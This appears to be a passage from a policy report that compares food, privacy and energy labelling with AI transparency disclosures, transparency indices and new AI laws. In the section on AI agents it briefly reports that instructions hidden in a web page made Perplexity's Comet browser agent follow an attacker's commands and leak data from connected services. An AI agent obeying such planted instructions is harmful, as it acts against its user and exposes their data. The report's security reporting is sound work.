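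Trans fat labeling shows how the details of a disclosure rule can give companies a target. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most American food labels, requires companies to declare this harmful fat but lets them write "zero" if a serving contains 0.5 grams or less. The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015) summarises an article in which Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects to this rule. The FDA defends the limit by saying that smaller amounts are hard to detect, but has acknowledged that they could be harmful. Someone who eats five servings with 0.4 grams each gets 2 grams of trans fat from a food labeled as having none.

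A company with 0.7 grams of trans fat in each serving therefore has a reason to cut it to 0.5, but no further. According to IFT, a food science organisation, 12% of the food products sold carried statements about trans fat, so companies evidently thought shoppers cared about it. That figure doesn't measure how many foods were reformulated, because a company can advertise that a food has no trans fat even if it never contained any.

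Privacy labels mostly give developers no threshold to get under. A developer who sends a user's location to an advertiser once a month has to make the same entry as one who sends it every minute, and can remove the entry only by stopping completely. This may partly explain why so few developers removed tracking from their labels, while Chile's cereal makers could avoid a warning by using slightly less sugar.

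### When the rule made products worse

Sesame became the ninth major allergen under US law on January 1, 2023. Companies already had to list it as an ingredient, with a few exceptions, but now also had to declare it as an allergen, according to the FDA. The law was meant to help people with a sesame allergy, who have much stronger reasons to read a label than someone choosing a cereal. In *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages*, Califf (2023), then head of the FDA, called allergen labels one of the most useful tools these people have.

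Some manufacturers responded by adding sesame to products that had never contained it. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, a bakery that makes sesame buns and plain buns on the same equipment has to clean it thoroughly in between. If it misses a few seeds, the plain buns contain an undeclared allergen and the bakery may have to recall them. By adding a little sesame to every bun and declaring it, the bakery saves on cleaning and avoids the risk of a recall. People with a sesame allergy can then no longer eat the plain buns, and they may not notice that the recipe has changed.

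FARE, a charity for people with food allergies, criticizes this practice but reports that the FDA said it doesn't violate the law. The agency later updated its guidance on how to prevent allergens from spreading between products, according to Food Safety Magazine.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites sesame as a case of over-reporting, which companies prefer because they are less likely to be penalized for it. A similar incentive led an Android developer to declare that an app collected phone numbers when it didn't. But the bakery's label is accurate because the buns do contain sesame, so checking it against the product would find no error.

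The rule failed because it penalized companies for undeclared traces of sesame but not for adding sesame deliberately. Other disclosure rules could have the same effect when it is cheaper to change a product to match a broad declaration than to make sure a narrow one is true. App developers rarely need to change their product, since ticking an extra box is free.

### How accurate the figures have to be

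No two boxes of cereal are exactly alike, so a label can only be roughly right. Regulators therefore set a tolerance, which is how far the measured amount may differ from the amount on the label. GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008), an audit of the FDA by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the American rules, which depend on the nutrient:

- For calories, sugar and fat, the food may contain up to 120% of the stated amount. A bar labeled as 200 calories can have 240.
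- For vitamins and other nutrients that occur naturally in the food, it must contain at least 80% of the stated amount. Juice labeled as having 50 milligrams of natural vitamin C must have at least 40.
- For nutrients that the maker adds, the food must contain at least 100% of the stated amount.

Companies are most tempted to understate what people avoid and overstate what people want, so the tolerances, with some exceptions, limit errors in those directions. The rule for added nutrients is the strictest because the maker controls how much goes in, whereas weather and soil affect the vitamins in an orange.

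A company that knows its bar has 235 calories can print 200 on the label and stay within the tolerance. Privacy labels have no equivalent margin because an app either sends a type of data or doesn't, though the stores' exemptions let developers leave out some data.

Almost every food label would be wrong if no margin of error were allowed. *Commonly consumed processed packaged foods in Bangladesh are unhealthy* (2023) compares the labels of 24 foods with laboratory measurements, and none had exactly the right figure for energy. Even with the European Union's tolerances, only 21% of the products had an acceptable figure for sugar and 38% for salt, although about a fifth had no figure for either.

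### What laboratories found in the United States

The FDA bought a random sample of 300 products in 1994, soon after the new panel became compulsory, and another 300 in 1996. It found 87% of the nutrient figures within the tolerances in 1994 and 91% in 1996. Accuracy was higher than average for the figures that most shoppers look at. In 1994, 94% of fat figures and 93% of calorie figures were accurate, according to Deseret News (1994). Bonnie Liebman of CSPI objected that the FDA had tested brand-name foods, and that shoppers still couldn't trust claims made by local bakeries and delis.

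Vitamins and iron did much worse, as GAO's figures show:

| Share outside the tolerance | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All nutrient figures | 13% | 9% |
| Vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Iron | 32% | 31% |

These results have become a standard example of how unreliable food labels are. Shen and colleagues, citing Heinzerling, write that 48% of products in the 1994 sample misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. GAO reports 48% for each vitamin separately and doesn't say how many products had both wrong. The vitamin results were also the worst in the sample, and two years later the error rate for vitamin C had fallen by three-quarters. The FDA's sample is better evidence of unreliable vitamin figures than of unreliable food labels in general.

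A vitamin figure normally fails the tolerances because the food contains too little of the vitamin. Companies may have been exaggerating, but vitamins can also break down on the shelf, so some of these labels may have been right when the food left the factory.

The 87% accuracy rate for food labels isn't directly comparable with the privacy audits, in which up to 81% of apps had a mismatch, because the FDA counted individual figures, while the app researchers counted any app with at least one error. If a panel has 12 figures and each has a 13% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of panels with at least one error is 1 − 0.87^12, which is also 81%. The real share was probably lower, because the errors were concentrated in a few nutrients. Food labels may still be more accurate than privacy labels, but the difference is smaller than the two percentages make it look.

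Tests of particular foods can give much worse results. *Assessment of the Accuracy of Nutrition Label and Chemical Composition* (2023) covers plant-based milks sold in Italy. The calorie and fat figures were outside the European tolerances in 83% of them, and most of those milks contained more than the label stated. The result can't be extended from this narrow category to food as a whole, but it shows that large errors can persist in products that anyone could test.

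### How rarely anyone checks

GAO warned from the start that laboratories would check few labels. It pointed out in *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) that companies had a lot of flexibility in how they arrived at their figures, and that government inspectors couldn't tell from a label whether the figures were right.

GAO found in 2008 that the FDA had run no random tests since the 1990s. Officials blamed a lack of resources and other priorities, and had no plans to resume the tests. The Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat and poultry labels, has apparently abandoned random sampling too, according to the Regulatory Review's summary of Heinzerling.

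The FDA kept testing products that looked suspicious. It tested 1,651 foods between 2000 and 2006, about 236 a year, and found violations in 24%. Inspectors often chose a product because something was obviously wrong, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar, so the 24% doesn't measure how accurate labels were overall or whether accuracy had changed since 1996. The FDA would have needed another random sample to find out, and 300 products would have been enough to compare with the earlier results.

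Counting inspections can also make oversight look stronger than it is. The FDA told Congress that it had examined about 28,000 food labels between October 2004 and December 2005. In that period it collected only 543 samples for nutrient analysis or label review and sent 56 warning letters. Food Ingredients First (2006) reported CSPI's complaint that for most of the 28,000, inspectors had only checked whether the package had a Nutrition Facts panel.

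Companies faced little risk of serious punishment. GAO counted 21 product seizures and two court injunctions over food labeling from 1998 to 2007. One injunction was against a bakery with a 20-year history of breaking FDA rules. The FDA was stricter at the border, where it refused about 2,500 food shipments a year for labeling violations. But many of those refusals were for faults an inspector could see, such as a missing panel or a label that wasn't in English.

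Lawsuits fill only part of the gap. Under federal law, competitors harmed by a misleading label can sue, but shoppers can't. Shen and colleagues cite POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company that sued Coca-Cola over how it described a juice. Consumer groups have to rely on state laws, and such cases are expensive. In *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law*, Heinzerling (2014) urges Congress to let ordinary citizens sue and, in the meantime, advises shoppers to treat a food label like a legal document drafted by strangers, mostly for the strangers' benefit.

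### Why food is easier to check

Even so, most of the figures on American labels in the 1990s were accurate without much checking. One reason may be that companies knew someone could catch their errors. Anyone can buy a box of cereal and send it to a laboratory, as the researchers in Italy and Bangladesh did with other foods. They don't need the company's permission, and the company doesn't know which box they will buy. The laboratory's measurement can then be compared with the amount on the label, and the label counts as accurate if the difference is within the tolerance.

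Auditors of privacy labels can get an app just as easily, but they can't see what happens to the data on the developer's servers. AI models are even harder to audit. Shen and colleagues point out that it is very hard to work out from a finished model what data the developer trained it on. A rival or regulator can't measure the share of copyrighted books in that data the way a laboratory measures the fat in food.

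A laboratory can measure the fat in a chicken, but testing the meat can't fully establish whether the farmer raised the bird organically. To check that, someone has to visit the farm or look at its records. Similarly, many of the statements in a system card about how a company trained its model can't be fully checked by testing the model alone.

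## What energy labels changed, and how their tests were gamed

An energy label reports how a product did in a standard test, which makes it the closest older equivalent of an AI benchmark score. Many buyers use these labels, but some look only at the grade and ignore the energy cost behind it. Manufacturers respond by building products that barely qualify for a grade. Outside testing can stop a company from making up its figures, but in Europe it didn't stop carmakers from getting test scores that ordinary drivers couldn't match.

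### How a product gets its rating

American refrigerator makers have to measure how much electricity each model uses in a year. They report the result to the Federal Trade Commission and print it on a yellow EnergyGuide label, along with the yearly cost at average national electricity prices. According to *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (Davis and Metcalf, 2014), the commission enforces the rules but doesn't have to approve each label. An EnergyGuide figure is therefore a self-report, like a privacy label, except that anyone with a suitable laboratory can repeat the test.

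The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a second, voluntary label, Energy Star, in 1992. The label is a logo with no figures. From April 2008, a refrigerator had to use at least 20% less electricity than the legal maximum for its size and type to qualify. If the maximum was 500 kilowatt-hours a year, models that used 300 or 400 qualified, but one that used 401 did not.

The European Union uses letter grades. For refrigerators, the grade has depended on an efficiency index:

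index = 100 × yearly electricity use / reference use for that size and type

A lower index means a better grade. Suppose a large refrigerator uses 250 kilowatt-hours against a reference of 400, and a small one uses 150 against a reference of 200. The large one has an index of 62.5 and the small one 75, so the large one can get the better grade even though it uses 100 kilowatt-hours more.

Grades also go out of date. By 2010 so many appliances had reached an A that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++, and many products then reached those grades too. In March 2021 the EU went back to a scale from A to G, with limits so strict that the A class started out empty. A refrigerator rated A+++ on the old scale could drop as low as F. Similarly, OpenAI retires tests that its recent models pass too easily.

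### What buyers do with the figures

The yearly running cost on an EnergyGuide label is a national figure, so it can be very wrong for a particular buyer. Because weather and electricity prices differ, the same room air conditioner costs about $28 a year to run in Washington State and $316 in Florida. Davis and Metcalf tested whether people would choose better if the label gave the average cost in their own state. They asked 2,440 Americans to make three imaginary purchases, each time choosing among three air conditioners that differed only in price and running cost. Some saw the national figures, and others saw figures for their state.

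The researchers judged the choices by lifetime cost:

lifetime cost = purchase price + yearly energy cost × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

Here T is the number of years the appliance lasts, and r is the rate at which people discount future money. With their values of 12 years and 13.7%, each dollar of yearly cost adds about $5.74 to the lifetime cost.

Suppose one model costs $50 more than another but uses 10% less electricity. In Washington it saves $2.80 a year, worth about $16 over its lifetime, so it's a bad buy. In Florida it saves $31.60 a year, worth about $181. A label based on the national average running cost of about $157 a year would imply a lifetime saving of about $90, making the model look worth buying in both states.

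People who saw their own state's figures chose air conditioners with a lifetime cost $10.12 lower on average than people who saw national figures, and about $23 lower in states where cooling is expensive. Both groups spent about the same on efficiency overall, but those who saw state figures spent more of it in states where it paid off. People who saw the national figures chose similar models everywhere, even though the label warned that costs depend on local rates and use. Immediately afterwards, most participants couldn't say whether their figures were national or local. They seem to have accepted the number without questioning it. They might pay less attention to it in a shop, where there is more to look at and real money at stake.

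*Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2017) found that giving car shoppers better information about fuel costs had no significant effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. The researchers ran one experiment at seven Ford dealerships and another online. They showed people the fuel costs of the cars they were considering, compared with familiar purchases such as 8.7 tickets to Hawaii. Online participants also had to answer a quiz question correctly before they could continue. The researchers later asked what people had bought, which gave them data on 375 buyers from the dealerships and 1,489 from the online group. The results rule out, with 90% confidence, an increase of more than 1.08 miles per gallon in the dealership experiment and 0.29 online.

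These buyers may have already known enough about fuel costs, or they may have forgotten the information by the time they bought a car. Some buyers could also have made better choices even though the average didn't change. In the air conditioner experiment, people gained mainly because the efficient models went to those who would use them most. The same could happen with cars if long-distance commuters bought more efficient ones and occasional drivers bought cheaper ones.

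In Europe, people credit energy labels with more influence than sales figures suggest. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) cites a survey in which 75% of people said the label directly influences which appliances they buy. In *How Effective are Energy Labels?* (2025), Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven studied refrigerator sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland before and after the label's scale changed in 2021. After adjusting for changes in size and other features, they found that the average energy use of the refrigerators people bought fell by between 3.3% and 4.2%, but they say they can't attribute this fall to the new labels.

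To isolate the labels' effect, they modeled how people choose refrigerators and gave the products on sale in February 2021 their new grades a month early. Energy use fell by only 0.7% in France and 2.2% in Germany, with the other two countries in between. Banning the two worst grades, F and G, would have cut energy use by 9.6% to 15.5%, but raised average prices by 6.4% to 9.4%. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of labels, because the old label was already influencing buyers and the model doesn't let manufacturers improve their products. Still, the Commission attributes only about 27% of the savings from its appliance rules to labels, and the rest to minimum standards, which ban the least efficient products.

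### How a grade can crowd out the cost

Simple labels can help people who would otherwise ignore energy use, but they can also give people who would have checked the energy cost a reason not to. *How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde, 2017) measured both effects using sales from a large American appliance retailer between 2008 and 2011. When the EPA tightened the Energy Star requirement in April 2008, 1,278 of the 2,524 refrigerator models on the market lost their star. The refrigerators hadn't changed, so Houde could compare sales of the same model in the same store with and without the star.

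On average, people were willing to pay between $30 and $57 extra for the star, depending on their income. But this average combines three very different kinds of buyer. Houde estimated how common each was from how sales responded to the star, prices and local electricity costs:

| Household income | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $99,999 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider local energy costs | 34% | 50% | 56% |
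| Rely on the star | 21% | 10% | 17% |
| Ignore energy use | 45% | 41% | 27% |
| Extra that star buyers would pay | $163 | $422 | $430 |

The amounts in the last row are in addition to the value of the energy a typical certified refrigerator saves. People may be paying for the satisfaction of helping the environment, or they may think the star means the refrigerator is better in general.

Someone who relies on the star can't tell a refrigerator that uses 400 kilowatt-hours from one that uses 300 if both have it. Without the star, some of these people would read the yellow label and find the difference. Houde calculates that buyers would be slightly better off without Energy Star, by a few dollars each. This assumes that the extra they pay for the star is a mistake. If they enjoy owning a greener refrigerator, the calculation undervalues the star. The calculation also assumes that the same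 refrigerators would be on sale without the star, although manufacturers would probably make less efficient ones.

Buyers respond similarly to European grades. In an experiment with about 5,000 households, Andor, Gerster and Sommer (*Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*) found that most people valued a better grade at more than the energy it saved was worth. Adding the yearly running cost to the label led people to choose more efficient products. D'Adda, Gao and Tavoni (*A randomized trial of energy cost information provision alongside energy-efficiency classes*, 2022) also added energy costs, but their refrigerator buyers moved to cheaper models with lower grades. The buyers' energy costs stayed about the same, so the better grades would apparently have saved them little. This is possible because grades are adjusted for size.

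More detailed figures don't help much if people have to go looking for them. Since 2021, new EU labels have had a QR code that links to a public database of about two million models. The database had 6.6 million visits in 2025, roughly three per model, and the Commission admits that the public doesn't know it well.

### Products that just reach the line

Manufacturers have little reason to go beyond a requirement if buyers can't see the difference. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) plotted the energy efficiency of refrigerators on the American market from 2003 to 2010. Most either just met the legal minimum or just qualified for the Energy Star label, and few did much better than the label required.

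The second group moved whenever the requirement changed. To earn the star, a refrigerator had to beat the legal minimum by 10% until 2004, then by 15%, and by 20% from 2008. The EPA usually announced a change a year ahead, and manufacturers used that year to start selling models that met the new requirement. After the change took effect, they dropped many of the models that had lost their star. They could charge 1% to 6% more for a refrigerator with a star, or about $13 to $78 on a typical $1,300 model.

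Chilean cereal makers did much the same when they cut sugar to just below the warning limit. Neither group cheated, because a refrigerator that just earns the star uses 20% less electricity in the test than the law allows. The threshold gave manufacturers a reason to improve their worst models, and the EPA could get further improvements by raising it.

With more grades, manufacturers have more targets, but they still aim for the thresholds. CLASP's *Evolving the EU Energy Label* describes how refrigerator sales in Europe were scattered across the range of efficiency before the label was introduced, then shifted towards models within its thresholds.

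### The gasoline-powered alarm clock

For most of Energy Star's history, a manufacturer could certify a product by sending the EPA a list of models that met the requirement. Congressional investigators tested this system by inventing four companies, with websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones, and applying to certify 20 products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 of the products got the star, two didn't, and three were still pending when the investigation ended.

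One of the approved products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its energy figures were plausible enough to pass the automated system, and officials admitted that probably nobody had read the product description. Another was an air cleaner, which the invented company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster attached. A computer monitor received the label within 30 minutes. Officials questioned a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any other on their list, but approved it after the invented company confirmed the figure by email.

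The program required an outside body to confirm the claims for only four of the 20 products. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the testing organization told them it had never heard of the product. They also rejected a light bulb because it had no certificate from an approved laboratory. The air cleaner had to meet a safety standard. The investigators left its test file number blank and said by email that the air cleaner met the standard, and officials accepted this without contacting the laboratory. The investigators never got an answer about the fourth product, a string of decorative lights. So requiring an outside test made a difference only when someone checked that the test had happened.

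GAO's investigation shows how easily a company could get a star with false figures, but not how many real companies did so. It also didn't cover checks on products already in shops. Officials told GAO that they relied partly on companies testing their competitors' products, and this caught some errors. Complaints from competitors led to a dispute over how LG had tested some of its refrigerators, and the Department of Energy ordered LG to remove the star from them by January 20, 2010. Houde describes what seems to be the same case, in which 21 models from two brands lost their stars after incorrect tests had understated their electricity use. The models' prices quickly dropped by as much as 15%.

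After GAO's report, the EPA moved towards independent testing before certification. Houde describes the result as a hybrid where some manufacturers need an outside certificate and others can still submit a list. Manufacturers complained about the cost. Houde estimates that if the program charged manufacturers a fee to use the star, buyers would pay almost all of it through higher prices.

Energy Star's future has since come into doubt for other reasons. American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star* cites a New York Times report that the EPA planned to shut the program down as part of a reorganization.

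Carmakers in the United States mostly run their own fuel economy tests, and the EPA repeats some of them. In 2012 it found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of many recent models. The government alleged that the companies had picked favorable results from a large number of tests instead of using the average. In 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and give up emissions credits worth more than $200 million, in a case that covered almost 1.2 million vehicles. The EPA had to repeat the tests to expose the overstatement, because the companies had run many tests and could have proved it if asked.

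In the EU, national authorities check appliances after they go on sale. In 2020, the European Court of Auditors cited a Commission estimate that 10% to 25% of products broke the rules on energy labels or minimum standards. Those rules also cover missing labels and paperwork, so the share of products with a wrong energy figure must be lower.

### When the test doesn't match the road

Outside laboratories ran Europe's fuel economy tests, but the results still became much less realistic. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official ratings with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers actually used. The drivers paid with a fuel card and typed in their mileage at the pump, which gave the researchers records of 66 million fuel station visits between 2004 and 2015.

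Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and the gap was fairly stable. In 2007 the EU announced limits on carbon emissions, which depend directly on fuel use, and several countries began taxing cars according to their ratings. The gap then grew every few years, and by 2014 new cars used on average over 50% more fuel than their ratings. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policies began was false, so if a car's rating improved by 2 litres per 100 kilometres, its real fuel use fell by only about 0.7.

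Most of these people drove company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. But that was also true before 2007, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew.

Carmakers could improve a test result in many ways without improving the car. Technicians put the car on a treadmill and drove it through a fixed series of speeds. A separate test measured how far it coasted. The rules didn't expressly forbid modifying the test car, so carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off the side mirrors, taped over the gaps in the bodywork and overinflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to run especially well at the speeds in the test. Carmakers paid the laboratories, so the laboratories had little reason to object.

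Independent testing could have kept the gasoline-powered alarm clock from getting a label, but it couldn't fix the European car ratings. Even a laboratory that no carmaker paid could follow the rules exactly, report the result honestly and still produce a misleading rating if the car had been specially prepared. The EU had to change the rules, and in 2017 it began replacing the test with a more realistic one.

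Car buyers may have gained overall from the gaming. A misleading rating can lead someone to buy the wrong car, a loss Reynaert and Sallee call a choice distortion. But meeting the new emissions limits honestly would have meant selling more efficient cars that buyers liked less. Gaming the test was cheaper, and competition led carmakers to pass some of the savings on to buyers through lower prices. In the researchers' simulations, buyers gained about ten times as much from the lower prices as they lost from being misled.

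Gaming benefited buyers but harmed the climate. The researchers estimated that the extra emissions cost about $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. The benefit to buyers also depended on carmakers having an emissions limit to avoid. In simulations without a limit, gaming made buyers worse off, mostly because carmakers charged more for cars that looked more efficient than they were. The limit also roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming the test while its competitors stayed honest.

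A label can also lose its legal basis if its test is unrealistic. The EU's label for vacuum cleaners relied on tests with an empty bag or dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, objected that this hid how much worse some cleaners perform as they fill up, and a court annulled the label in 2018. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing a replacement.

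## What AI developers disclose, and what the law requires

AI developers publish a lot about how their models perform in tests, but very little about their training data. Most still decide for themselves what to report, whereas food companies have to fill in a panel designed by the regulator. As a result, readers can rarely compare two models item by item. California and the European Union now require some disclosures, and New York will from January 2027. Only the EU law comes with a standard form.

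### What the leading developers leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their main model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities gave each company one point for every item it disclosed from a list of 100, such as how much data it used or which outside organisations tested the model before release. Of these items, 34 concern what went into the model, including data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it after release. The score does not measure whether the disclosures are true.

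Seven companies wrote reports about their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The researchers then sent the results to the companies, whose corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points. A company can therefore score higher just by putting more effort into the exercise.

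The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the drop came from changes to the index itself. Four of the 13 companies were new and averaged only about 22. Without them, the average would have been about 49. The researchers also made the questions harder and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. For example, a company used to get a point for almost any description of what its model could do, and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025.

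Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into their models, and Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. Several developers are fighting copyright lawsuits, which gives them a reason not to describe their data, and competitors could learn from the details. But IBM earned all 34 points, so a company can disclose this information.

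IBM's customers may be part of the explanation. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many of these points as the rest. Unlike someone who downloads a chatbot, a bank can ask where the training data came from before it signs a contract.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which is a more worrying gap for safety. If the training data included the test questions and answers, a model may score well from memory and do much worse on new questions. No company published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of the model's safeguards either.

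The index covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so some of these gaps may have closed since then.

The ranking also depends heavily on the checklist. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) puts xAI among the best companies, with about 80% of the available points. It assigns almost half of its points to safety tests and serious risks, and only 15% to data. It also covers newer documents, including the one for xAI's Grok 4.1. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that xAI had shared nothing about the earlier model's risks or how it reduced them.

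The grading may have been more generous too. Mamirov and colleagues collected documents with an automated web search, then had three language models vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, mentioned or absent. This cost under $3 for 50 models, but a language model can rate a long passage as informative when it isn't. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent for part of their research, and it often turned up useful information they had missed, but also irrelevant material that looked relevant.

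### Products built on another company's model

Many AI products run on a model that another company made. This is especially common for agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip with little supervision. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. For each field, they record what they found or that they found nothing, and they don't give agents an overall score.

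They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. Gaps were much more common in the eight fields about safety and testing, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were missing. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only agent with information in all eight. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in just one. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests.

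A missing entry doesn't prove that the developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The others may have had nothing to add, or may not have thought commenting was worth their time.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card. Nearly all relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so their developers could point to the underlying model's system card. But an agent can do things that the model alone can't. Perplexity's web browser Comet, for example, can act on websites without the user's approval. In 2025, security researchers found that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet follow an attacker's commands, and that other attacks could extract data from connected services. Testing the model in a chat window might not reveal either problem. Perplexity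 had published research on defending against hidden instructions, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety test results for Comet itself.

Apple holds app developers responsible for the SDKs in their apps, but most companies that build agents have no comparable duty to report how another company's model behaves inside their product.

### Why two cards are hard to compare

Two apps in the same store have privacy labels with the same categories in the same place. To compare two AI models, a reader has to find the documents for each, which may include a system card, a blog post and a technical report, and then work out which parts cover the same subject.

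Mamirov and colleagues found 947 section names in the documents of five leading developers and in 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, and even license information appeared under eight. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's design, but only about 65% mentioned safety testing, often superficially.

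Test scores are hard to compare when the test settings are missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the measurements lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or the limit on answer length. The results come from a community database, so developers may have published some of the missing settings without anyone copying them across.

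Test settings can change the score. Suppose two developers both report 80% on the same programming test, but one gave its model a single attempt at each problem and the other counted the best of five. The first model is probably much better, but a reader who doesn't know the settings would think the models were equally good.

A second party's results would help reveal such differences, but Reuel and colleagues found results from only one party for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that system cards also often describe outside tests only vaguely.

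### Proposals for a consumer label

None of these documents is a consumer label, which is a short, standard summary for people choosing a product. Cao and colleagues point out that the United States has no comprehensive federal rule requiring standard disclosures to users of AI products. The EU requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but doesn't specify a format for the notice.

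Several groups have proposed labels for AI. AI Nutrition Facts, which looks like a food nutrition label, covers the type of model, how the service uses data and how long it keeps it, and whether a human oversees the results. The Open Ethics Label, modeled on energy labels, covers where the data came from and what kind of algorithm the service uses. Both mostly describe how a product works, and a buyer couldn't learn from either how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

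Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed the *Impact Assessment Card*, which centers on an AI system's risks. The top of the card gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under EU law. The middle section lists its benefits, its risks, what the developer has done about those risks, and some technical details. The last section explains how to report a problem and lists any certifications. The researchers developed the card with 12 people in focus groups, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public.

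The card describes one use of an AI system, not a model, which makes sense because the same model can be fairly harmless when it suggests recipes and dangerous when it recommends doses of medicine. But a general chatbot would then need many cards, or one so broad that readers would learn little from it. Privacy labels avoid most of this problem because an app's data flows depend much less on what the user asks for.

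None of these labels has become common on consumer products. The closest equivalent in regular use is in healthcare, where organisations increasingly describe AI tools on a standard card from the industry group CHAI, according to Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*. Hospital staff choosing software are more likely to read the card than patients are. Wasi and colleagues complain that most existing AI labels have no standard data format or version numbers, so software can't compare them or tell when they are out of date. They propose a file with fixed fields for bias, energy use and the origin of the data. Governments could then refuse to buy AI products without one, as the US government did with lists of the components in software.

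Privacy labels became common because Apple and Google wouldn't accept an app without one, and no one with that kind of power has backed an AI label.

### What app stores ask about AI

App stores could give AI labels the same push, but their rules on AI have mostly dealt with narrower problems. In November 2025, Apple changed its review guidelines to require apps to disclose clearly when they will share personal data with another company's AI, and to get the user's permission first. This privacy notice appears inside the app, and the change added no AI entry to the store label. ChatGPT's privacy label covers what OpenAI does with people's messages, but it doesn't help users judge whether the answers are safe to rely on.

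Google Play's policy on AI-generated content, which dates from early 2024, requires apps that generate content to let users report offensive results without leaving the app. This could help Google find bad apps, but someone choosing between two chatbots learns nothing from it.

Steam, a large online store for computer games, has something much closer to a privacy label. In January 2024 its owner, Valve, added questions about AI to the form developers complete before they can sell a game. The form separates content made with AI beforehand, such as background art, from content AI generates during play. For the second kind, developers must also explain how they will stop the game from producing illegal material. Valve shows much of the developers' answers on the game's page. In January 2026 it clarified that the questions concern content that players encounter, not AI tools that only help developers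 work faster.

The Steam notice has the main strength of a privacy label, since buyers find it in the same place for every game. But developers describe their use of AI in their own words, so one may write a single vague sentence and another a detailed list. Buyers can easily tell whether a game has a notice, but not which of two games uses more AI. The notice also mainly covers where the content came from, which many players want to know for artistic or ethical reasons, but they learn little about safety from it.

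### What the law requires

Governments can require disclosures from companies that sell AI outside any app store. Four laws matter most:

| Law | Who must disclose | Main disclosures | To whom | Starting date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Summary of training data | The public | January 1, 2026 | None set in the law itself |
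| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Safety plans, a report on each new model, serious incidents | The public and the state | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Similar to SB 53, plus who owns the company | The public and the state | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Summary of training data, technical documentation | The public, regulators and businesses that build on the model | August 2, 2025 (two years later for older models) | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

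AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Developers must post the documentation on their own websites. It must cover the sources and size of the data, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law requires only a high-level summary and doesn't prescribe a form.

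A summary may be too general for the people the law is supposed to help. Shen and colleagues distinguish between describing a dataset and letting people check whether a particular item is in it. Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained its model on her books. Under AB 2013, she can learn that the data includes copyrighted books, which she probably assumed already. To find out whether it includes hers, she would need to search the data, and the law doesn't give her that right.

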